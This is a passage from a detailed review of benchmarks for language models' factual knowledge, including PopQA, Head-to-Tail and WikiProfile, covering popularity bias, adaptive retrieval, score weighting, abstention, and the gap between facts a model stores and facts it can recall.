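Adaptive Retrieval can also save money, because prompts are shorter without retrieved passages. Running GPT-3 cost $0.46 per 1,000 questions from memory and $2.80 with BM25's passages. With thresholds, davinci-003 used BM25 for 40% of the questions, which brings the cost to 0.4 × 2.80 + 0.6 × 0.46 = $1.40, half the price of always searching. The most accurate version didn't save money this way, since GenRead cost $3.25 and Contriever $3.08. Small models gained little in accuracy or cost, because they answered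 so few questions correctly from memory that they had to search for nearly every one.

The thresholds depend on both the model and the retriever, so a developer who changes either must set them again. PopQA also makes the task easier than in practice by providing each question's relation and the identity of its subject. For a real question about Michael Shelley, a program would first have to identify which Michael Shelley the user meant, or it might look up the wrong person's page views. Page views also don't show whether a fact about a famous entity is rare, so the system may answer an unusual question about a president from memory when it should search.

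### The long-tail subset

Later researchers often use only the PopQA questions about subjects with fewer than 100 page views a month, which number 1,399, just under 10% of the total. The monthly period comes from the *Dataset Card for PopQA* by Akari Asai, one of the set's creators. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, and Sun, Liu and Shao (2026), in *CQC-RAG*, also describe the views as monthly, but Crespin and colleagues describe them as weekly.

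The difference is large, since 100 views a week is about 430 a month. For example, a PopQA question in *ballast evalsets*, a collection of test questions, asks for the occupation of George Rankin, whose article had 142 views a month. He would belong in the subset if the limit were 100 a week, but not if it were 100 a month. The mistake doesn't affect comparisons between studies that use the same 1,399 questions, but it makes the subjects sound more popular than they are.

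KARLA shows how high scores on this subset can now go. Crespin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to write a query with a subject and a relation whenever they are about to state a fact. A program looks up the object in the YAGO knowledge base and inserts it into the text. The table compares this method with answering from memory and with graph RAG, which puts all of YAGO's facts about the subject into the prompt. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

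| Parameters | Memory | Graph RAG | KARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.4 | 54.5 | 78.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 22.3 | 55.0 | 79.0 |
| 4 billion | 23.4 | 56.2 | 80.9 |
| 8 billion | 27.3 | 58.7 | 80.6 |

With KARLA, the smallest model did almost as well as the largest. When Crespin and colleagues made every lookup fail, the scores fell to between 17.7% and 27.2%, about what the models scored from memory, so the gains came from the lookups.

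These scores do not mean that KARLA could find 80% of obscure facts in ordinary text. YAGO takes most of its facts from Wikidata, which is also the source of PopQA's questions and answers, so YAGO usually contains the right fact in the right form. Crespin and colleagues also replaced ambiguous names with Wikipedia article titles. This prevents mix-ups between entities with the same name, but a title such as "Michael Shelley (mathematician)" reveals the person's occupation. KARLA also adds a short description of the subject to the prompt, and removing it lowered the scores by 13 to 23 points. Some of that loss may come from descriptions that contain the answer, such as "Australian politician" when the question asks for someone's occupation.

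The form of the searchable text can matter just as much. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) compares retrieval on PopQA's tail with a method that writes the facts into a model's weights. When each entry in the search index was a single clean sentence, BM25's first result contained the answer for 98% of the questions, and the model answered 97% correctly. With the facts written into its weights, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 82% correctly, and one with 4 billion answered 90%. But when the index held larger chunks of text, as in typical commercial systems, retrieval did worse than writing the facts into the weights.

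### What the subset leaves out

A system that always searches will usually score best on the long-tail subset, because models answer so few of these questions correctly on their own that a bad passage can rarely turn a right answer wrong. The subset therefore can't measure whether searching harms a system's answers about famous subjects, or whether the system skips searches when it should. Testing only on this subset can also change the ranking of retrievers, since BM25 beats NV-Embed on PopQA's long tail but does far worse on frequent entities.

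*KARLA* also labels its column of subset scores simply "PopQA", so a reader might mistakenly compare Qwen3's 27.3% from memory with the 35% that GPT-3 scored on the full set. Because the subset is small, raising accuracy on it from 27% to 81% would add only about five points to a score on all of PopQA.

Crespin and colleagues also ran a test that included famous entities, and it revealed a weakness in graph RAG that the subset would have missed. They took 400 entities from four levels of popularity and replaced each entity's facts with those of another entity of the same type. Paris, for example, might receive London's population and area. They then asked 1,072 questions to see whether the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would give the new facts. With graph RAG, it did so 89.1% of the time for the least popular quarter of the entities, 93.2% and 92.3% for the middle two quarters, and only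 77.8% for the most popular. KARLA scored between 95.6% and 97.3% in every group.

With graph RAG, the model sometimes answered from memory instead of using the facts in its prompt. Davinci-003 made the opposite error, switching from correct answers to wrong ones when given bad passages. Both errors can affect questions about famous entities because the model already has an answer in memory. The made-up facts are an extreme case, and ignoring a claim that Paris has London's population would often be sensible. But the same behavior may also cause a model to ignore a correct update, such as the name of a company's new chief executive.

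### Templates, scoring and old page views

PopQA's questions are less natural than the ones people ask. Hardly anyone would type "In what country is Pierre?" without some context. Mallen and colleagues tried several templates and found that results changed little, but they caution that their findings may not apply to naturally occurring questions.

Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, tested how wording affects individual answers by writing ten versions of each PopQA question and giving them to Llama 2 models from 2023. For questions about screenwriters, the scores varied more between versions as popularity rose. They interpret this as a sign that popular subjects put models under strain. A simpler explanation is that a model that hasn't learned who wrote an obscure film scores zero on all ten versions, so its scores don't vary. If it has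 learned who wrote a famous film but answers only seven of the ten versions correctly, its scores vary a lot. Either way, the result shows that a test that uses a single template can be wrong about whether a model has learned a fact, especially one about a popular subject.

Mallen and colleagues score leniently, counting an answer as correct if an accepted answer appears anywhere in it, even inside another word. For George Rankin, the accepted answers include "politician" and the abbreviation "pol", so a model that called him a police officer would get credit. *In-Cell Learning* avoids this by matching only whole words. Long replies also have an advantage, since a model that lists five occupations has five chances to be right.

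PopQA's page views have been getting out of date since 2022, and Mallen and colleagues warned that their measure of popularity depends on when it is taken. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports a slight decline in views of some scientific topics on English Wikipedia in the second half of 2024. Views of featured articles in German, French and Spanish also fell, most sharply in Spanish. If every article lost the same share of its views, the popularity ranking would stay the same, but more subjects would fall into the subset with fewer than 100 views a month. An article with 105 views would enter it after losing 5%. Uneven changes would also alter the ranking.

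Researchers can easily fetch new page views because every question includes its subject's Wikidata identifier. But a subset chosen with the new numbers would contain different questions, so its scores would not be comparable with those published for the original 1,399.

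## Head-to-Tail: how one model can earn very different scores

Head-to-Tail, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues published in 2023, has equal numbers of questions about head, torso and tail entities and a separate score for each group. Comparing these scores shows how much better a model does on famous subjects than on obscure ones, which can't be measured with a test made up only of obscure subjects, like PopQA's long-tail subset. Anyone can also use the separate scores to recalculate the overall score for a different mix of questions. For questions about films, switching from equal groups to the mix found in the database cuts the overall score by almost three-quarters.

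### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 18,171 questions. About half (9,132) come from DBpedia and cover general knowledge, which Sun and colleagues call the open domain. The rest concern films and television (3,093 questions from IMDb), books (3,000 from Goodreads) and academic research (2,946 from MAG and DBLP, two databases of scholarly publications).

Each group accounts for a third of the total popularity of its entity type, so the groups contain very different numbers of entities. The table gives the share of entities in each.

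| Type of entity | Measure of popularity | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb titles | Votes | 0.01% | 0.05% | 99.94% |
| IMDb people | Votes for their best-known titles | 0.48% | 1.21% | 98.31% |
| Goodreads books | Ratings | 2.31% | 5.35% | 92.35% |
| MAG articles | Citations | 0.70% | 3.60% | 95.70% |
| DBLP scholars | Works written | 2.44% | 15.36% | 82.20% |
| DBpedia entities | Facts | 1.30% | 15.77% | 82.93% |

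The questions come from 423 templates, 393 of them for DBpedia. Sun and colleagues left out facts that change over time and added details, such as a book's publication year, where a title might be ambiguous. They used each template equally often for head, torso and tail entities, so the three groups have the same mix of relations.

The prompt tells the model to answer in as few words as possible and to say "unsure" if it doesn't know. It includes two example questions, one about the capital of China and one about the capital of Wernythedia, an invented country. The example answer to the second is "unsure". Each reply counts as correct, wrong or unsure, so the three rates add up to 100%. Partly wrong answers count as wrong, and empty ones as unsure. ChatGPT graded the replies against the reference answers, and its grades matched human judgment on 98% of the 840 replies that Sun and colleagues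 checked.

*ComparisonQA* (2024) criticises benchmarks of this kind for relying on few templates. The criticism applies more to the book questions, which have only four templates, than to the DBpedia questions. The exact wording seems to matter little. When Sun and colleagues rewrote the film questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences, ChatGPT's accuracy changed by no more than half a point in any group.

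### GPT-4's scores

The best of the 16 models tested was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The table gives its percentage of correct answers.

| Subject | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films and television | 59.3 | 55.0 | 10.9 |
| Books | 22.8 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Academic research | 15.8 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Open domain | 47.6 | 36.5 | 27.3 |
| All questions | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |

For films, nearly all the drop in scores comes between torso and tail. Even the least popular torso titles have a sizeable audience, but a random tail title may have almost none. The DBpedia scores fall more evenly, perhaps because the number of recorded facts separates famous entities from obscure ones less sharply than votes do.

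All 16 models scored lower overall on the torso than on the head, and lower still on the tail. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA did no better in any group than the 33-billion-parameter version, although both were trained on the same text. This is weak evidence against the steady gains from size that Kandpal and colleagues found, because they measured them per tenfold increase in size and this is only a doubling.

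### Results that popularity doesn't explain

On questions about books, GPT-4 scored 1.5 points higher on the torso than on the head. With about 1,000 questions in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points, so the gap may well be due to chance. ChatGPT also did better on the torso, but the other 14 models did better on the head.

The choice of book questions mattered more than the popularity of the books. When Sun and colleagues kept only the kinds of question that users are likely to ask, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 39.1% on books but by only two points on films. A model's overall score therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of relations as well as entities. Some errors came from shared titles. Stuart Woods wrote the *Choke* published in 1996, but when asked for its author, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title.

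GPT-4 scored 46.0% on the most popular tenth of the head questions, only 5.7 points above its score for the whole head. The gain is small partly because the top tenth combines different subjects. GPT-4 scored 63.5% on the top tenth of film questions but 25.3% on the top tenth of academic ones, since even highly cited researchers are less well known than film stars. The top tenth also includes little-known people credited on famous films, such as Debbi Datz-Pyle.

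A relation's popularity had a weak effect on scores. Sun and colleagues divided DBpedia's relations into thirds by their number of facts, then merged the head and torso because those groups had few questions. GPT-4 scored 42.9% on these common relations and 36.8% on rare ones, whereas ChatGPT did better on the rare ones, with 22.3% compared with 18.6%. Thirteen of the 16 models did better on common relations, mostly by a few points or less. The common group has only 522 questions, from perhaps 22 templates, so a few unusually easy or hard relations could move its score.

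Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons why rare relations are no harder than common ones. The more convincing is that a model can usually work out what a relation means from its name. The other is that facts involving rare relations often concern famous entities, but the benchmark asks about equal numbers of head, torso and tail entities for each relation, which should remove most of that advantage. A common relation can also produce rare facts, such as the birthplace of a village doctor.

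### Reweighting the scores

Equal groups give GPT-4 the following score on films:

(59.3 + 55.0 + 10.9) / 3 = 41.7%

If each group instead counts in proportion to its number of titles, the score is

0.0001 × 59.3 + 0.0005 × 55.0 + 0.9994 × 10.9 = 10.9%

or about 11%. Some of the questions in this part of the benchmark concern people rather than titles, but using the shares for people gives 11.7%, which is hardly different. For DBpedia, the same two calculations give 37.1% and

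0.0130 × 47.6 + 0.1577 × 36.5 + 0.8293 × 27.3 = 29.0%

The table adds a third mix of 90% head, 5% torso and 5% tail questions to imitate a test set dominated by famous entities.

| Subject | 90% head | Equal groups | By number of entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films and television | 56.7 | 41.7 | 10.9 |
| Books | 22.6 | 21.3 | 17.4 |
| Academic research | 14.9 | 10.0 | 4 to 5 |
| Open domain | 46.0 | 37.1 | 29.0 |

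Every row uses the same answers from the same model. A weighted average can't leave the range of the group scores, so the choice of weights matters most when the groups differ widely, as they do for films. For books it hardly matters. (The academic figure is a range because the shares differ between articles, journals, conferences and scholars.)

The weights can also change which model scores higher. On films, ChatGPT scored 51.3% on the head, 46.4% on the torso and 6.4% on the tail, while Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, scored 39.2%, 33.9% and 10.7%. If the three groups are weighted equally, ChatGPT leads by 34.7% to 27.9%. If they are weighted by number of titles, Llama 2 leads by 10.7% to 6.4% and nearly ties with GPT-4. With the head and torso kept at equal shares, Llama 2 overtakes ChatGPT once the tail makes up about 74% of the test.

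GPT-4's overall score of 30.9% also depends on how much weight each subject gets. Half of the questions come from DBpedia, where GPT-4 did fairly well. If the four subjects counted equally, it would have scored 27.5%.

### What the weights stand for

When popularity is measured by votes, ratings or citations, weighting the three groups equally roughly reflects public attention, since each group receives a third of it. Weighting them by number of entities reflects the whole knowledge base, so an obscure film counts as much as *The Matrix*.

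Both estimates are approximate because the benchmark samples entities evenly within each group, which affects the attention estimate most. Titles just below the torso get a disproportionate share of the tail's votes, but an even sample of the tail's 7.5 million titles consists almost entirely of much more obscure ones. If half of the tail's votes went to titles that GPT-4 handles as well as torso titles, its vote-weighted tail accuracy would be about 33%, and its overall score would be 49% instead of 41.7%. Weighting the groups equally therefore probably underestimates how well GPT-4 would answer questions distributed like the votes.

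Sampling evenly within groups works better for the estimate by number of entities, but not perfectly. An entity can appear in a question only if the database has the relevant fact, and entities with many recorded facts fit more templates. The sample therefore leans towards the better-documented entities in each group, so the true score over all entities may be lower than 11% for films and 29% for DBpedia.

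For DBpedia, popularity is a count of an entity's facts, so equal groups don't represent public attention. GPT-4's score of 37.1% is therefore closer to an estimate of how much of DBpedia's content it could reproduce, and 29.0% is closer to its accuracy on a typical DBpedia entity.

### Choosing weights for a purpose

An estimate of the average user's experience should use weights that match what people ask. This requires a log of real questions, but Sun and colleagues point out that the query logs of the major search engines and language models aren't public. Outsiders can use equal shares of traffic instead, though this is an imperfect substitute because people may vote for films they would never ask about.

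Someone deciding whether a model could replace a database needs to know its coverage. Sun and colleagues had this question in mind, since they ask in their subtitle whether language models will replace knowledge graphs (knowledge bases made of triples). Weighting by number of entities or facts is the natural choice for this purpose, because a film database missing nine-tenths of films would be of little use as a catalogue, however good its records of the famous ones.

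For worst-case reliability, a developer who wants to promise a minimum standard should report the lowest group score instead of an average. A user who asks only about obscure research gets the 3.9% accuracy of the academic tail, however well the model scores on other groups. The groups must be large enough, because the lowest score among many small groups will often be low by chance.

Reweighting works only for groups that a test contains. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that MMLU and BIG-bench, two widely used general benchmarks, lean heavily towards head knowledge and contain almost no local history, indigenous knowledge of plants or niche technical specifications.

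A simple random sample has the opposite problem. Of 3,093 titles drawn at random from IMDb, about two would come from the torso on average, and probably none from the head. Sampling each group separately and applying the weights afterwards is usually better, and the Head-to-Tail data allow this. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* uses a related method for its 3,000 entities, choosing their popularity distribution when it builds the set. Its code is public, so testers could build a set with the mix they need.

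### Wrong answers and abstentions

Accuracy scores "unsure" the same as a wrong answer, even though a user who hears "unsure" can look elsewhere. In a SimpleQA example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 52%.

These rates should be split by popularity, just as accuracy is, because they can move in different directions. The last column below gives the share of a model's answers that were wrong, excluding questions it declined.

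| Model and group | Correct | Wrong | Unsure | Wrong, as share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.3 | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4 | 19.7 | 46.9 | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 46% |
| Llama 2, head | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 | 65% |
| Llama 2, torso | 13.2 | 33.0 | 53.8 | 71% |
| Llama 2, tail | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.4 | 86% |

GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about tail entities than about head entities because it answered "unsure" much more often for tail entities. Llama 2 answered "unsure" about equally often in every popularity group, so wrong answers replaced correct ones as the entities became less popular.

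GPT-4's lower rate of wrong answers doesn't mean that its answers about the tail were more trustworthy. On films, it was wrong on nearly the same share of head questions (14.8%) and tail questions (14.7%), because it answered three-quarters of the head questions but only a quarter of the tail questions. Of the answers it gave, 20% were wrong on the head and 57% on the tail. Books were an exception, with 52% of its answers wrong on the head and 42% on the tail.

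One way to combine the rates is to subtract a penalty for each wrong answer:

score = correct − c × wrong

Here c is the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a correct one. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1 and 75% when c is 3. *ConfRAG* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets c to 1. With that value, GPT-4 scores 44.5 on head films, 38.1 on torso films and −3.8 on tail films. Weighting the three groups equally gives an overall score of 26.3, but weighting them by number of titles gives −3.8, which means more wrong answers than right ones.

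The penalty also reverses the ranking of Llama 2 and ChatGPT on tail films. Llama 2 had more correct answers because it attempted three times as many questions, but it was wrong on 44.9% of all the questions, compared with 11.8% for ChatGPT. With c at 1, ChatGPT scores −5.4 and Llama 2 scores −34.2.

Encouraging a model to answer is more useful on the head than on the tail. When Sun and colleagues changed ChatGPT's prompt so that the worked example used the same template as the question, it answered "unsure" less often. Across all subjects, correct answers rose by 8.9 points on the head and wrong answers by 7.5. On the tail, correct answers rose by 5.9 points and wrong answers by 9.7. If right and wrong answers count equally, the change raised the score on the head but lowered it on the tail, a difference that an overall average would hide.

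Huang and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, to respond that it was unsure about questions it had been getting wrong. They also instructed it to answer only if confident. On DBpedia questions, wrong answers fell from 26.0% to 5.2%, but correct answers also fell, from 52.0% to 31.5%, so with c at 1 the score barely changed (26.0 before, 26.3 after). With a higher penalty, the training would clearly improve the score. The trained model declined to answer most often on the tail and least often on the head.

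Abstentions can also be used to decide when to search. Huang and colleagues used the trained model's answer when it gave one and searched when it abstained. On CRAG, a set of simple and complex factual questions, this was correct 62.3% of the time, compared with 61.1% for always searching, and it cut the median response time from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds. However, this method doesn't search when the model gives a wrong answer about an obscure entity instead of abstaining. Adaptive Retrieval based the decision on page views, which required identifying the entity first.

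### Newer models

GPT-4's scores on Head-to-Tail are old, and there appear to be no published results for any leading model from 2025 or 2026. The closest results come from Huang and colleagues, who used the benchmark's scripts to generate 600 new questions each from DBpedia and IMDb, again split equally between head, torso and tail. Before the extra training, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 52.0% of the DBpedia questions and 44.8% of the IMDb questions. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that Google released in 2025, correctly answered 19.5% and 17.2%, and nearly all of its other answers were wrong rather than "unsure".

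These figures can't be compared with GPT-4's to measure progress, because the questions, prompts and scoring differ. Such differences can change scores a lot. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3 70B averaged under 9% across the three groups of the benchmark's DBpedia questions, while its close successor, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 52.0% in the other study. A minor update is very unlikely to account for most of that difference.

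Tao and colleagues also stopped Llama 3 70B from answering "unsure". Its accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% on the head and from 6.0% to 12.7% on the tail. The gap grew from 5.2 to 10.3 points, so popularity bias seems to have doubled if one subtracts the scores. If one divides them instead, the bias seems to have stayed about the same, because the head score was between 1.8 and 1.9 times the tail score both times.

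Other tests show that the gap persists in newer models. *LUMOS* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models from 2024 and 2025 on its own head and tail questions, with five examples in the prompt and instructions to reason before answering. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.9% on the head and 60.3% on the tail, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 91.4% and 67.2%. *CommonWhy* (2026) asks for explanations that combine facts about an entity with common sense. Its head and tail questions use the same rules, so the reasoning should be equally hard, but every language model tested did worse on the tail.

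## WikiProfile: facts that models store but fail to recall

A closed-book model can get a question wrong because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but couldn't recall it. Accuracy scores don't distinguish the two, and researchers usually took low scores on tail entities to mean that the model hadn't learned the facts. Calderon and colleagues, who call the two cases empty shelves and lost keys, built a test called WikiProfile to separate them. They found that the leading models of 2025 had stored nearly all of the test's rare facts but often couldn't recall them.

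### Passages, questions and decision rules

WikiProfile has 2,150 facts from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. Each fact links a subject to an object that comes later in the text, and each has ten tasks.

Two tasks test whether the model has stored a fact. In one, the model receives the article's text up to the object, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In the other, a question about the fact replaces the unfinished last sentence. Both imitate the context in which the fact probably appeared in training. Four more tasks test recall without the passage. Two are direct questions that ask for the object, and two are reversed questions that ask for the subject. Each direction has one question worded like the article and one worded more like everyday speech. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

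Each model answers every task eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the replies. Partly right and unclear replies don't count, so the grade for a task is

grade = correct replies / (correct replies + incorrect replies)

Two rules turn the grades into a verdict:

stored: the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks

recalled: the grade is above 0.5 on all four questions

Calderon and colleagues measure recall both with and without thinking, where the model reasons before answering. They measure storage only with thinking turned off, so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts.

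One of their examples is that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Suppose a model gives these numbers of correct replies out of eight, and all its other replies are wrong:

| Task | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 7 | not tested |
| Answer a question after the passage | 6 | not tested |
| "Where did Oasis play their first show?" | 6 | 8 |
| The same question in the article's wording | 7 | 8 |
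| "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" | 2 | 7 |
| The same question in other words | 3 | 6 |

The model has stored the fact but fails both reversed questions without thinking, so the fact counts as recalled only with thinking. If thinking had raised either reversed question to only four correct replies, the fact would count as stored but never recalled, because four correct replies give a grade of 0.5 and recall requires a grade above 0.5.

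### Results for 13 models

The table shows percentages of all the facts. The last three columns add up to the "stored" column, apart from rounding.

| Model | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Stored, never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
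| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

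With thinking turned off, Gemini 3 Pro stored but failed to recall about 26% of the facts, and GPT-5 about 34%. GPT-5.2, though newer, stored and recalled fewer facts than GPT-5.

In the Gemma 3 family, larger models store more facts and directly recall a larger share of the facts they store. That share rises from 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24%, 37% and then 47% at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better, but the table supports only the first half of this. The share of all facts that a model stores but can't recall does grow with size, mainly because larger models store more facts.

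The two rules also account for some of the difference between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one task to count as storing a fact but all four to count as recalling it. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its stored facts and both reversed questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65%. In roughly half of its failures, it passed both direct questions and failed only on the reversed ones. If the test used only direct questions, GPT-5's failure rate on stored facts would be 17% rather than 35%.

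On the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so models often recognise an answer they can't produce. However, the answer to a reversed question is frequently the article's title, which may make it easier to recognise.

### Popular and obscure pages

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the pages, using page views from February 2023 to June 2025. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the stored facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21.3 points. Other leading models also had storage gaps of only a few points, but their recall gaps often exceeded 25 points.

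Little of the popularity gap comes from storage. Gemini 3 Pro stored and recalled 84% of the popular facts (0.995 × 84.6%) and 60% of the rare ones (0.945 × 63.3%). If it had stored the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the 60% would rise only to 63%.

Requiring a model to pass all four questions widens the recall gap. GPT-5's results in the two directions were almost independent, since multiplying its pass rates of 82.9% and 74% gives 61%, close to the 65% of stored facts on which it passed all four questions. If the same is true of Gemini 3 Pro, and both directions were equally hard, its recall rates correspond to pass rates of about 92% and 80% in each direction. Requiring it to pass both would then widen a 12-point gap to 21 points. Even 12 points is more than twice the storage gap, so the main finding holds, but the size of the recall gap depends on how many ways of asking about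 each fact the test includes.

The leading models store most of the rare facts in WikiProfile, so their low scores on the tail come mainly from failures of recall. This differs from the explanation given by Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues, who attributed low tail scores to facts that models had failed to learn. Their explanation still fits the smaller Gemma models. Gemma 3 4B had a much larger storage gap than the leading models, and for the three smallest Gemmas the recall gap was not substantially larger than the storage gap.

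A likely reason is that developers usually include Wikipedia in training text, so a model has been trained on even rarely viewed articles and can continue them. A popular fact also appears in many other documents, with different wording and with the two entities in a different order, which gives the model more ways to recall it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) offers some support from models' internals, reporting that they store facts in ways specific to the format of the task. If so, a fact can count as stored for only some kinds of prompt.

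### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but didn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The improvement is surprising because questions such as where Oasis first played don't seem to require reasoning.

With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts rose by 20.1 points on the rare group and 11.3 on the popular group, which cut the gap to 12.5 points. But the rare group had more room to improve, and thinking removed only 55% of its failures, compared with 73% for the popular group. The model went from being 2.4 times as likely to fail on a rare fact as on a popular one to being 4 times as likely.

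Thinking made answers more consistent in models trained to think. Calderon and colleagues therefore ruled out the possibility that it helped these models mainly by varying their answers, so that one of the eight was right by luck. Gemma 3 models, which had to be prompted to reason step by step, did show signs of this effect. When they reasoned, they were more likely to get at least one reply right but less likely to be right most of the time.

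Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two ways that thinking helps models recall simple facts. The extra tokens let the model do more computation, whatever their content, and writing down related facts helps it recall the answer. For the Boardwalk question, a model might first list what it remembers about Manchester bands of the early 1990s. But a model that invents a related fact is more likely to give a wrong final answer. This is presumably more of a danger with obscure entities, because the model has fewer correct facts to list about them.

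Training can also improve recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to reward a model's occasional correct answers, which taught the model to recall those facts directly. The method adds no new knowledge, so it works only on facts that the model already sometimes gets right.

### Guessing from the passage

A model might pass the storage test by guessing the missing words from the passage instead of remembering them. Guessing would be hard for a passage about a Glasgow band that breaks off at "along with bassist", where the answer is Bobby Paterson, but easier if the answer were a country or a sport. Calderon and colleagues told the program that picked the facts to reject easy ones, such as the country in which Johannesburg lies. However, the passage also had to point to a single answer, and the instructions give "banana plants" as an excellent choice for what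 Panama disease infects, although a model could probably guess that answer from the word "Panama".

Given the same passages, Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14% of the facts, so most of the answers can't be obvious from the text. But a stronger model also guesses better, and nobody knows how often GPT-5 could succeed by guessing. Testing it on articles about events after its training ended could measure this, because it would have to guess.

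In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models a much smaller hint, the first token of the right answer. They tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and counted only answers longer than one token. In English, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's wrong answers, while a random first token lowered accuracy.

Even a one-token hint carries information, since few bassists have names that start with "Bobby". To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared the right first token with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and had equal probability under the model. The models continued the right token more confidently. Reasoning without the hint could also recover most of the answers that the hint had corrected. This is good evidence that some wrong answers are failures of recall, though it concerns errors in general, not those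 on tail entities in particular. At least half of each model's errors remained even with the hint.

### How obscure WikiProfile's facts are

The high storage rates are partly due to the design. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to have stored, because they also wanted to measure storage in small models. They started with 10,000 articles and dropped those whose opening section had fewer than 50 words.

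From the facts that passed the first checks, the researchers drew 5,000, balanced by topic and answer type. They then discarded any fact with a trivial or ambiguous question, and any for which a model using Google Search found several possible answers, which left 2,150. As in other test sets, facts about obscure subjects probably failed these checks more often. The researchers give the rejection rate at each step but don't split it by page views, so the size of this effect is unknown.

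Some reversed questions were also given extra clues. For example, several films could have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the program added the director's name to the question. The added name makes the question fair but also makes the answer easier to recall.

Every fact comes from Wikipedia, so even the least viewed fifth of WikiProfile leaves out the many entities that have no article. The storage rates of 95% to 98% therefore apply to well-documented facts in English and may be much lower for other facts.

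### Asking for everything a model knows

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski give a model the name of an entity and tell it to list every fact it knows as triples, rather than asking about facts chosen in advance. The entities come from a random sample of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, each with at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata. For each entity, the researchers collect the article and up to 20 web pages, from which a language model extracts about 110 reference facts on average. Another model then judges precision, the share of the tested model's statements that the documents support, and recall, here the share of the reference facts that those statements cover.

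For one house in the sample, the Donald L. Conner House, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the architect, address and year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 listed only five facts and included none of these. GPT-5.4 named the wrong architect and put the house in the wrong town.

The table shows the results by number of Wikidata statements.

| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
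| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |

GPT-5.4's statements about obscure entities were almost as reliable as its statements about popular ones, but they covered less of the reference material. The prompt may have caused some of this difference in coverage. It includes guidance that a very popular subject may have 50 to 100 facts or more, and a less popular one as few as 5 or 10. A model that follows this guidance will list fewer facts about an obscure entity even if it has stored more. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4% when the prompt suggested longer lists.

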